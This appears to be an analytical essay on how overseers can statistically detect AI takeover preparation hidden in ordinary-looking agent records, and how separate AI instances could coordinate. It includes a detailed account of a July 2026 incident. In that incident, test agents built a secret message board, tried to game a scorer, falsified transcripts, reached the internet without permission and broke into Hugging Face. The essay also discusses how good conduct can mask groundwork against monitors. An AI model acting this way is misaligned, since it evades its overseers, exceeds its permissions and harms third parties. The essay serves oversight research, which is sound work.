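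*Groundwork by good conduct* is identical to good work. Suppose an agent does 500 tasks well, so the firm lets it approve larger payments, then work without sign-off, and eventually manage other agents. Each task was harmless, unsuspicious and correct, and the whole record is excellent. If the agent is misaligned, the trust it has earned may be more useful for a takeover than any number of permissions it doesn't need for its work.

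### Whether good work can be preparation

One might object that conduct identical to good work is not preparation. An honest agent's reliability may also make a later takeover easier, because it encourages the firm to give AI systems powers that a later, misaligned model could inherit. If that reliability counts as preparation, so does almost everything useful that an AI does, and the term becomes as overbroad as Pozen says the mosaic theory is. The objector can add that the firm, not the agent, raises the stakes by giving the agent more responsibility.

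Two agents with identical records can have different dispositions, and so would act differently once they had authority over payments. One would keep approving genuine payments, while the other would use its authority to lock out the staff. Similarly, a bookkeeper who is honest for ten years in order to gain sole control of the accounts and steal from them has been preparing the theft all along, even though an auditor would find nothing wrong with the books.

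Courts sometimes reason this way. In *Swift v. United States* (1905), a case about monopoly in the livestock trade, the U.S. Supreme Court held that when a common intent joins lawful acts into an unlawful scheme, "the plan may make the parts unlawful". McMahan likewise places weight on whether a torturer knowingly and intentionally adds to a great harm.

The reply seems right about the danger, but it doesn't help an overseer find the misaligned agent. A court can look for letters or witnesses that reveal a plan, but an overseer who has only records of good work has no comparable evidence. Pooling those records doesn't create any, because if a well-behaved agent would have produced each of 1,000 records, it would also have produced all 1,000 together.

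Suppose an agent would misuse its authority only if it could approve payments above $1 million. Even after 10,000 flawless runs below that limit, its overseers couldn't distinguish it from an agent that would never misuse its authority. Letting it approve larger payments could reveal the difference, but perhaps too late to prevent harm. The overseers could instead test it with a convincing simulation of that authority. Misuse in the simulation would be strong evidence of a bad disposition, but good behaviour could mean either that the agent is trustworthy or that it recognised the test.

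Ordinary records are more useful if the agent's good work is uneven. An agent that works well only to gain trust has a reason to try harder when there is trust to be gained. Overseers could count how often it asks for powers it doesn't need, or compare its work on tasks that lead to wider responsibility with its work on equally difficult tasks that don't. Better work on the first kind of task would be some evidence that the agent is working only to gain trust, though honest agents may show the same difference, perhaps because their developers trained them mainly on tasks that people checked. If the difference were larger in misaligned agents, their conduct would not be identical to good work, and overseers could look for the larger difference.

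If the agent's work is uniformly good, the firm has to decide how much responsibility to give it without knowing its disposition. Parfit's 1988 draft includes a similar choice. Ten miners are trapped by rising floodwater in one of two shafts, each equally likely. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another gate does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine either way. Parfit says the rescuers should close the third gate, even though they know one of the others would save an extra life. A firm that gives an agent limited responsibility may also know that its choice is not ideal, because the limits are too strict for a trustworthy agent and too loose for a treacherous one.

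Such limits also affect what overseers can learn from records. If an agent can get everything it needs for a takeover through good work alone, the first bad action in its record may be the takeover itself. Otherwise, it has to take further steps that well-behaved agents take less often or rarely combine, and overseers might find those steps in pooled records.

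## How much many weak signals can reveal

Overseers who pool records need to know how much each ordinary-looking step counts as evidence and how many such steps justify an alarm. The answers are encouraging if the overseers know which step to count and how often well-behaved agents take it, but much less so if they have to search for the pattern or guess that rate.

### How evidence adds up

The usual measure of evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an observation if a theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. Suppose again that misaligned agents keep a permission in 2% of runs and well-behaved agents do so in 1%. A kept permission then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds that the model is misaligned. Odds of 1 to 1,000 would become 1 to 500, and few firms would act on that.

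*The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), a Second World War codebreaking paper that remained secret for decades, explains how to combine many such ratios. The ratios multiply if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the theory was true could not use one piece to predict another. A codebreaker might have thousands of ratios to multiply, so Turing added their logarithms instead, in units called decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and about three double them.

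Turing's example estimates the odds that a man died of heart failure, which kills one man in five, though Turing admitted his figures were probably hopeless. The man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. These facts add 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, or 18.1 in total. The starting odds of 1 to 4 equal about −6 decibans, so the final figure is 12.1, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour.

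In the invented firm, each kept permission adds 3 decibans to a model's score. Each returned permission subtracts 0.044, because misaligned agents return them slightly less often (98% of the time instead of 99%). Over 1,000 runs, a misaligned model would keep about 20 permissions and return 980, for a total of about 17 decibans. After 3,000 runs the total would be about 51 decibans, enough to raise the odds of misalignment from 1 to 1,000 to more than 100 to 1. A well-behaved model's score would fall by about 14 decibans every 1,000 runs.

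Research on detecting AI-written text gives an exact limit on what a single record can reveal. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that when two sources are similar, even the best detector catches real cases only slightly more often than it raises false alarms. The difference between these two rates is at most the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between any event's probability under one source and its probability under the other. For a single run in the invented firm, this distance is one percentage point.

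If both sources are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is half of one minus this distance (Schnell 2026, *Who Wrote This?*). An overseer who judged a model by one run would therefore be wrong at least 49.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An overseer who suspected any model that kept 15 or more permissions across 1,000 runs would be wrong about 9% of the time.

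### How many runs an overseer needs

An overseer may not know how often a misaligned AI would keep permissions, but can still watch for a rise above the base rate. The number of runs needed to notice one is approximately

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² p(1 − p) / δ²

- n is the number of runs.
- p is the base rate.
- δ is the rise above the base rate that the overseer wants to notice.
- α is the chance of a false alarm when the rate has not risen. z_α is how many standard deviations above its average a bell-shaped quantity has to be for chance alone to take it that far with probability α. A standard deviation is the typical size of chance variation.
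- β is the chance of missing a real rise, and z_β is the matching number of standard deviations. The chance of noticing the rise, 1 − β, is the test's *power*.

Pooling works because the extra steps grow in proportion to n, while chance variation grows only with √n.

Suppose a misaligned AI adds 50 kept permissions a day to the firm's usual 100. With 10,000 runs a day, δ is 0.5 percentage points. If the firm accepts a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and wants 90% power, z_α is 3.09 and z_β is 1.28. The formula gives 4.37² × 0.0099 / 0.000025, or about 7,600 runs. The fuller formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, also accounts for the larger chance variation at the higher rate and gives about 8,600 runs.

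So the firm needs roughly 8,000 runs, less than a day's work, and by then the AI has taken only about 40 extra steps. The overseer would expect 80 kept permissions and find about 120. That excess is more than four times the count's normal variation of about 9. A reviewer reading the same 8,000 records one at a time would find the same 120 permissions, but each one would be twice as likely to have an ordinary cause as to be groundwork.

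If the takeover needs 200 steps, the firm notices the problem with 160 left. This is the best case for aggregation. But halving δ quadruples n, so slower groundwork is much harder to notice.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The overseer in this example was already counting kept permissions. Suppose instead that the overseer knows only that the groundwork is one of 50 equally common, unrelated kinds of step. Counting all 50 together would add so much irrelevant variation that the firm would need about 380,000 runs, or 38 days.

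Testing each kind separately would work better, but some tests will then look alarming by chance. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell a story by the statistician John Tukey about a psychologist who runs 250 tests and reports that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A colleague points out that chance alone should have produced 12.5. Similarly, an overseer who tests 10,000 patterns a day, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, should expect ten false alarms.

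The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm chance by the number of tests. With 10,000 patterns, each test may then raise a false alarm only once in 10 million times, so z_α rises from 3.09 to 5.20. The formula now gives about 17,000 runs, still less than two days' work, and about 21,000 for a million patterns. A wide search therefore needs little extra data, provided the overseer can list the patterns in advance and knows the base rate of each.

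A reliable base rate may be harder to get than more runs. If the firm measures the rate on the model it suspects, and that model has kept extra permissions from the start, the overseer will record 1.5% as normal and never see a rise. Comparing some instances with others won't help if they all share the same weights and habit. An older model that the firm trusts might give a cleaner comparison, but only on work that both models can do.

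Base rates also change for innocent reasons. Suppose the firm's rate typically moves up or down by 0.25 percentage points from week to week because the mix of projects changes. A rise of 0.5 points is then only two standard deviations, and a rise at least that large happens by chance in about one week in 44. Even with a million runs in that week, the overseer would only know the rate more precisely, not why it had risen.

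Turing gave a similar warning. He considered three messages in a new cipher that all had the same two letters in the same places, and calculated odds of about 60 to 1 that this was a general rule. He then called the argument partly fallacious, because it compared the rule only with pure chance and ignored "other theories not yet suggested". An overseer who compares misalignment only with chance may likewise overlook other explanations, such as a badly written project template.

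Text detectors show how badly a baseline from one group can fit another. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though an AI had now contributed to the essays. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had unusually predictable wording, and people writing in a second language often write predictably for innocent reasons.

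Those detectors are now old, and Schnell also cites a study that reported near-perfect results with detectors built for one particular exam. The firm likewise needs separate base rates for different kinds of work. It shouldn't measure how often agents keep permissions on software projects and apply that rate to accounting.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that an important result on combining text samples depends on the same assumption, and on knowing both sources exactly. If each faulty project template affected 20 runs, the firm's agents would keep permissions in batches of 20, and the 80 kept permissions expected in 8,000 runs would come from about four batches. Chance could easily produce six batches, which would add 40 permissions, the same number the groundwork added. The firm would then need about 20 times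 as many runs, or 15 days' worth.

Treating correlated signals as independent also inflates a likelihood ratio. Twenty kept permissions add up to 60 decibans of evidence if they are independent, but may amount to only about 3 if they all come from one template.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate test raises mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site that each day produces a million log records and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Only 2 records in 100,000 would then contain traces of a break-in.

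Suppose the software flags all 20 of these records and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 harmless records. It raises about 20 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 66% of its alarms are true. If it catches only 70% of the 20, that share falls to 58%. But if it catches all 20 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms are true. Axelsson expected the staff to stop paying attention to alarms long before the share of true ones fell that low.

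Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of real systems. Several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to meeting it. Those results are more than 25 years old, and Axelsson called his own starting probabilities subjective. He also stressed that nobody had proved the requirement impossible for such systems to meet. But his arithmetic applies to any search for rare events. A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, accepts the problem and analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all.

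Aggregating signals reduces false alarms because the overseer makes fewer judgements. If the overseer applies a test with a 0.1% false-alarm chance to each of 10,000 runs a day, it raises about ten false alarms a day. If the overseer applies it once a day to the total count, it raises about one every 1,000 days.

The firm still has to consider how likely groundwork was in the first place. Suppose one model in 1,000 is doing groundwork at the pace in the example. A single test with 90% power would correctly flag 0.9 models in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about one, so slightly less than half of alarms would be correct. A second alarm would make groundwork almost certain if it were independent of the first. But the same faulty template could cause both, so the firm should look for innocent causes before rerunning the test.

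### Knowing that something is wrong, but not where

Bonferroni's correction works well when at least one test gives a very strong result. Groundwork might instead affect many user accounts slightly, without making any of them stand out. Tukey suggested asking whether the whole collection of tests contains more significant results than chance would produce, and called this *higher criticism*. It uses the score

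HC = √N × (F − a) / √(a(1 − a))

Here N is the number of cases (such as accounts), a is the fraction of innocent cases that chance would put above a chosen threshold, and F is the fraction of all cases that the overseer finds above it. The score is how far F exceeds a, in standard deviations. For Tukey's psychologist it is −0.43, so there is no excess. Donoho and Jin extended the method by trying many thresholds and taking the highest score, because an overseer can't know in advance which threshold will show the excess most clearly. This also makes high scores more likely by chance, so they raised the score needed to trigger an alarm.

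Suppose the firm's agents work in a million accounts and a misaligned AI has done groundwork in 1,000 of them. The overseer scores each account by how many more permissions it has kept than is normal, and those 1,000 accounts average about two standard deviations above normal. More than 20,000 innocent accounts would score that high by chance. Donoho and Jin simulated a signal of this size and rarity, and they report in a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), that the scores with and without the signal were well separated.

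For example, if the threshold is three standard deviations, about 1,350 accounts should exceed it by chance, and the overseer finds about 1,520. That excess is 4.5 standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance. But only about 170 of the 1,520 accounts contain groundwork. With a threshold of four standard deviations, the overseer finds about 56 accounts, of which 25 contain groundwork. The other 975 accounts with groundwork fall below the threshold.

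Whether any test can detect such a signal depends on how rare the affected cases are and how far each one stands out. The mathematician Yuri Ingster found the exact boundary, and Jin later found it independently, according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021). Let the affected share of cases be N^(−s), so that a larger s means rarer cases, and let each affected case average √(2r ln N) standard deviations above normal, so that a larger r means a stronger signal. When N is very large, detection is possible if r is greater than

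- s − ½, when s is between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − s))², when s is between ¾ and 1

Below this boundary, no test does much better than guessing. For a million accounts, the formula gives these values:

| Affected accounts in a million | Standard deviations above normal at the boundary |
|---|---|
| About 250 | 1.7 |
| About 32 | 2.6 |
| About 4 | 3.6 |

Well above the boundary, an overseer can also identify the affected cases. Between these two regions, an overseer can tell that something is wrong but not which cases are affected.

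The boundary is exact only as N grows without limit, and an overseer close to it may need far more cases than exist to detect the signals. In one of Donoho and Jin's examples, the expected excess was still slightly below the approximate alarm level with ten billion cases.

A likelihood-ratio test can also detect everything above the boundary, but unlike higher criticism, it requires the overseer to know the strength and rarity of the signal. Tests that look only for the highest scores miss part of the detectable region, mainly when there are many weakly affected cases. Adding up all the scores doesn't work either. If 250 accounts in a million are each three standard deviations above normal, they add only 750 to a total that typically varies by 1,000. But the overseer would find about 71 accounts above four standard deviations instead of the 32 expected if every account were normal, a very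 clear excess. Adding evidence worked for the single model because every run came from the same source, whereas here the innocent accounts contribute most of the noise.

Higher criticism still depends on an accurate model of innocent behaviour. In gene measurements from leukaemia patients, Donoho and Jin found a score that should occur by chance about once in 20,000 times under a theoretical model. When they shuffled the data to estimate the rate directly, they got about once in 100. They also report that the standard method can perform poorly when the cases are strongly correlated, although later versions can use known correlations.

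A result like this is good evidence of a problem, but it doesn't reliably show which accounts are involved. If the firm closed all 1,520 accounts above three standard deviations, it would close about 1,350 innocent ones and miss more than 800 that contain groundwork. It could still withdraw unneeded permissions from every account. It could also suspend the model everywhere, since all the instances share the same weights. That would be costly, and the firm would have to justify it with a statistical excess that might still have an innocent cause.

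Investigators could also collect more evidence on each account. If the groundwork continues at the same pace, four times as many runs would double an affected account's average score, from two standard deviations to four. About half of the 1,000 affected accounts would then exceed four standard deviations, along with only about 32 innocent ones. That list would be useful, but waiting for the extra runs would give the AI four times as long to prepare.

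### Patterns that counting cannot find

An overseer can't detect takeover preparation by counting single steps if the preparation shows only in how the steps are combined. Each step occurs at its normal rate, so it is equally likely whether or not an AI is preparing a takeover. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the total evidence stays at zero however many steps the overseer counts.

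The overseer has to count combinations instead. Donoho and Jin describe a version of higher criticism for finding a few related pairs of measurements among many unrelated ones. It counts the pairs in which both measurements rank high and compares that count with the number expected if the measurements were unrelated. In small simulations with 1,000 pairs, the method worked well even when only 1 or 2% were abnormal.

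Larger combinations are harder to test. A firm that records 1,000 kinds of step has about 500,000 possible pairs and 166 million possible triples. Testing that many requires a much stricter threshold, but this takes only moderately more data. The bigger problem is that most combinations almost never occur. If three unrelated steps each occur in 1% of runs, all three occur together in one run in a million, or about once every 100 days in the invented firm. The firm would need many years to learn how often its well-behaved agents combine them. It is probably better to work out which combinations would be dangerous and investigate each occurrence, without waiting for a statistically significant number.

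No method can distinguish takeover groundwork from good work in the records if the two have the same *joint distribution*, meaning that a misaligned AI and a well-behaved one are equally likely to produce any given set of records, including the combination and order of steps. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so the best detector does no better than chance, and more data of the same kind cannot help. This could be true of an AI that prepares for takeover by behaving well.

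Chakraborty and colleagues prove the more hopeful result that enough independent samples will reveal any difference between two fixed sources. In principle, only a perfect match between the sources prevents the overseer from telling them apart, but the number of samples required grows with the inverse square of the distance between them, and a firm's models and projects may change long before it has collected enough. Schnell adds that a longer record never makes the best possible detector worse, but may not improve it unless the additional material also differs between the sources.

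Schnell also contrasts a text detector, which has only a finished essay to work with, with the interrogator in Turing's imitation game, who can ask another question. Testing an agent with simulated authority is like asking another question, because it can produce evidence missing from the existing records.

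## Whether separate instances can serve one plan

In the invented firm, the 200 permissions that instances kept threaten the staff only if some agent can eventually use them together. Something has to direct the instances' separate steps to the same end, though the instances don't have to meet or agree on anything. One agent could manage the others, agents could build on traces that earlier agents left behind, they could pass their goals on to other agents, or they could all make the same choice because they share weights. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI used at least the first three of these routes in an attack that no human had planned.

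### Four routes to a common end

An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a job among other agents, and many ordinary AI products use one. A misaligned orchestrator could ask 200 helpers to keep one permission each and give every helper a plausible reason, so the helpers themselves could be well-behaved. This route is the easiest for an overseer to detect, because the orchestrator's own record contains all 200 requests and anyone who reads it has a good chance of noticing them.

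Instances with no common memory can still affect one another through any place they can all write to and read from, such as a shared folder or a code repository. For example, one agent may leave a note for its own use, and another may find it a week later and act on it. This influence is harder to follow because the agents' separate records show two ordinary steps, saving a file and opening one, and a reviewer would have to notice that it was the same file.

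Some notes that one agent leaves for another pass on a goal as well as information. A run may last an hour while 200 steps of slow groundwork take months, so later agents have to take up the goal for the work to continue. An agent that inherits the goal may mistake it for a legitimate instruction, and can then serve a misaligned plan even though it had no such aim when it started.

Finally, instances might make matching choices without any message. A model's weights and its input together determine how likely each possible next step is. Two instances with the same input have the same probabilities, although the software usually picks at random among the likelier steps, and two runs rarely have exactly the same input. Suppose each instance that keeps a permission can choose among 1,000 systems, and p₁ is the chance that it chooses the first system, p₂ the second, and so on. The chance that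 two instances choose the same system without communicating is

M = p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₀₀₀²

If every system is equally likely to be chosen, M is 0.1%, and 200 instances would spread their permissions over about 180 systems. If a shared disposition leads each instance to choose the staff login system 30% of the time, and otherwise to choose evenly among the rest, M rises to about 9%. On average, 667 instances would then leave 200 permissions on the login system.

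Making matching choices is not enough for instances to finish a plan reliably, because no instance has information about how many permissions the others have kept or when there are enough to act. An instance could check the login system, but it would then also be relying on traces left by the others. An overseer can also count the excess permissions that build up on one system.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

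Two detailed accounts describe how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in a given program. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability, and meant to isolate every agent from the internet and from the other agents. From July 7 it launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for several days. About 95% of those that later joined the attack were instances of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other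 agents. Nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

Some of the tasks were apparently impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join these discussions.

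On July 8, an agent with one of these tasks realised that all the agents drew software from the same internal storage service. It left a request for help there that the others could read. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found this improvised message board and posted over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

The next morning, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself on the board. The founding agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent began dividing the work among hundreds of others. METR estimates that this coordinator sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from it, often through other agents. The agents had used traces, an inherited goal and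 an orchestrator within about ten hours of the first message.

The agents were trying to find a general way to deceive the test's automated scorer. They could already work out the answers the test asked for, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances so that the others could learn from them. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the results, even if it ran for a very long time.

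The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. On July 9, the founding agent noticed a restricted dataset on the site that might contain useful clues, and asked whether anyone had login credentials. The next day, another agent found working credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed online. On July 11, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI reports that they gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

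METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% quickly joined in. It also had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to these labels, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the labels closely.

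Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but otherwise carried on, and a third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

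### The signals before the attack

According to OpenAI, the first such message came almost two months before the July 8 message board. An agent in training needed a missing file and left a note asking others to upload it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left the first note in the shared storage | OpenAI describes no response |
| About May 26 | Agents reached the internet, partly with information from such notes | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and saw disallowed internet access |
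| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the storage as a message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity made the storage service unavailable | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control, took the service offline and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on July 7 |
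| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably the attackers |

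By the end of June, people at OpenAI had seen agents exchange messages, reach the internet without permission and scan the internal network. Yet OpenAI writes that when the storage service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what the communication meant. It accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. OpenAI recognized the attack nearly ten weeks after the first note.

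The earliest signals were weak. A note asking for a missing file does no harm, and a reviewer who found only that note on May 12 would have had little reason to expect a break-in at another company. By July, this excuse was weaker. The part of the storage that agents used as a board eventually held almost 19 million entries besides the messages themselves, and METR's impression from a sample was that fewer than 5% of these came from ordinary use. By then, an overseer who looked would not have needed subtle statistics to see that something was wrong.

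When OpenAI rebuilt the service on July 6, it erased all the messages, but agents had a new board running within about two days. The agent that started the main new board did not know of any other board. OpenAI explains that the research model had trained during the weeks when the first board was available. Agents had sometimes left notes in shared places as a form of memory, and other agents had found them and started to cooperate. Training then reinforced this habit, so it remained in the model's weights after OpenAI deleted the notes.

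OpenAI later measured this habit in one of the model's training runs. Serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, so an overseer who only counted unauthorised messages would have missed the rise.

On July 19, agents running on another internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the storage and used it to regain administrator access. The two groups had no agreement, and many of the earlier agents had stopped running a week before.

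### Reading the records afterwards

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The investigators could not read them all, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free.

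At that price, reading the invented firm's 10,000 daily runs would cost about $3 million a day. Most runs in an ordinary firm would be far shorter, and a routine check would not involve reading the same material dozens of times. Still, cost is probably one reason overseers are unlikely to read everything as thoroughly as these investigators did.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected mainly for signs of intrusion, but later estimated that they contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. For the third visit, it instead searched for every run that mentioned the message board, which produced a nearly complete set. The investigators then traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact step at which an agent had written them.

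METR calls its AI readers "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large part of the data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A reader also described an agent that had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reader to look again, it suggested that the first reader might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change.

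The readers also shared weights with some of the agents they were investigating. METR noticed no lies, but could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it, since instances of that model had joined the attack. If an overseer asks a model to review its own copies, the reviewer may join in what they are doing. Using a different model would reduce this risk, though two models from the same company may have been trained in similar ways.

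Agents had learned to falsify transcripts so that they showed a different action or result from the real one. METR found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The entries were small, obvious tests, but an early search for deception missed them. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's findings in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, unless the two accounts refer to different logs.

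METR's independence had limits too. It took no payment, but OpenAI set the range of dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR also admits that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI was forthcoming.

### How closely the attack resembles groundwork

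The incident is strong evidence that separate instances can serve one plan. Nobody told these agents to cooperate, and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, but they found one another, divided up the work, and continued it after individual runs had ended. No agent had to foresee the whole attack, which grew out of one agent's request for credentials that another answered a day later.

It is also a clear example of an organisation failing to put separate signals together, partly because different staff saw different pieces. A warning that seemed minor to one group never reached the people who could have recognised its importance.

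The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems would quietly prepare a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test. Their aims were misaligned, since OpenAI would certainly have rejected them, but METR found no sign that the agents were trying to gain lasting control over people. The most important steps were also not innocuous, because any single record of an agent breaking into a company's servers would plainly show wrongdoing.

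METR also found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to avoid human attention. They discussed their cheating openly in their chains of thought, and most of their deception was aimed at the automated scorer or at security software. An AI preparing a takeover would have strong reason to be more careful, so its records would probably contain much less evidence of what it was doing.

OpenAI argues its normal safeguards would have caught the agents. In its products, a second model can review risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI ran this reviewer on a set of records from the attack and says the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. It also says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

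Both claims come from OpenAI, which made them after it knew what had happened. OpenAI calls the reviewer results preliminary, and judging its safeguards was outside the scope of METR's work. Still, the claims are plausible for agents that wrote down what they were doing, though they offer little reassurance about steps as ordinary as keeping a permission.

### Copies that agree and copies that fight

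The attack also provides some evidence about the fourth route, in which copies make the same choices without communicating. Two agents invented personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, and METR believes the second did not copy the first. At least three agents seem to have worked out how to falsify their records before a shared method spread, although METR's reconstructed times could be wrong. Agents also understood messages that seemed far too terse for an outsider to understand. METR suggests they may have shared implicit context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

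None of this isolates the effect of shared weights. The agents had the same tools and faced the same obstacles, so capable agents from different companies might have had the same ideas. To test this fairly, researchers would put a group of copies of one model and a group of different models in the same situation, prevent all communication, and compare how often choices match within each group.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied related questions in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 13, 2026). *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the work, describes eight experiments that each put several Claude instances in a shared environment. In one, three simulated computers each ran an identical Claude instance, and a fourth ran a shared program. Each instance had to convert the program into a different programming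 language, so their instructions were incompatible.

According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026), an account from Thailand's computer security response team, the copies began attacking one another to compete for space on the system. Identical weights were therefore not enough to produce a common plan when the instances had conflicting tasks.

This result is consistent with the Hugging Face attack if copies tend to react alike. *Multiagent AI Systems in Production*, a summary by the software vendor ZenML, lists among Anthropic's findings that agents tended to make similar decisions, were susceptible to collusion, and escalated when their objectives conflicted. Agents that react alike will help one another when a single trick would solve everyone's problem, as it would have at OpenAI, but they may all fight when only one of them can succeed.

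For a takeover, it therefore matters whether an AI's aims refer to itself. Copies that each want *their own* task to succeed may want incompatible things, while copies that want the same state of the world, such as AI systems being in control, share a goal regardless of which copy achieves it. The fight between Anthropic's agents is evidence against the idea that copies will side with one another merely because they are copies. It isn't evidence that copies of a scheming model would turn on each other, because Anthropic's agents had conflicting tasks and no such shared goal.

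### Whether a large conspiracy would give itself away

Experience with people suggests that large conspiracies are fragile. Every extra member is another person who might talk, lose their nerve or make a mistake. If each of n members independently has a chance q of reporting the plan, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 700 members of a plot independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.09%. By this reasoning, a takeover that needed hundreds of instances would be very unlikely to stay secret.

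The agents at OpenAI kept quiet anyway. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that tried to warn people and found none, and only three to six that considered it. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise notes no current evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. If each of the 700 members had chosen independently, with more than about a 0.4% chance of reporting, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been less than 5%.

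But copies of a model are not independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training produces a model whose instances always report such plans, and a 99% chance that it produces one whose instances never do. Before anyone knows which model they have, each instance has a 1% chance of reporting, as in the first calculation. Yet the chance that all 700 stay silent is 99%, and would be the same for 7,000. Recruiting another copy adds almost no risk of a report if it would make the same choice as the copies already involved.

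Real instances fall between these extremes. One agent refused to join and a few thought about reporting, so circumstances and chance still produce some variety. Even a little variety matters in a large enough group. If each instance independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting, a plan with 5,000 members would stay secret less than 1% of the time. Shared dispositions therefore weaken the objection considerably but don't remove it.

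Large groups can also fail through confusion, and this one often did. Agents overwrote one another's work, mistook one another's identities and crashed their own runs. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. The agents also spent days trying to defeat a scoring check that OpenAI had never switched on. They could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had already worked out. A group of people with different backgrounds might have included someone who tested whether the check was on, whereas copies may well all make the same mistake.

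People can also notice a large group of instances by its activity, even if no member reports it. Before the attack, agents in earlier test runs set off a network alarm in June and overloaded the storage service in early July. Small preparatory steps would be harder to notice. An instance that keeps one permission on an orchestrator's instructions has no large plan to reveal, and 200 such steps spread over months would not overload anything. The leakage argument is therefore most convincing against plans in which many instances know the purpose or must exchange a lot of information.

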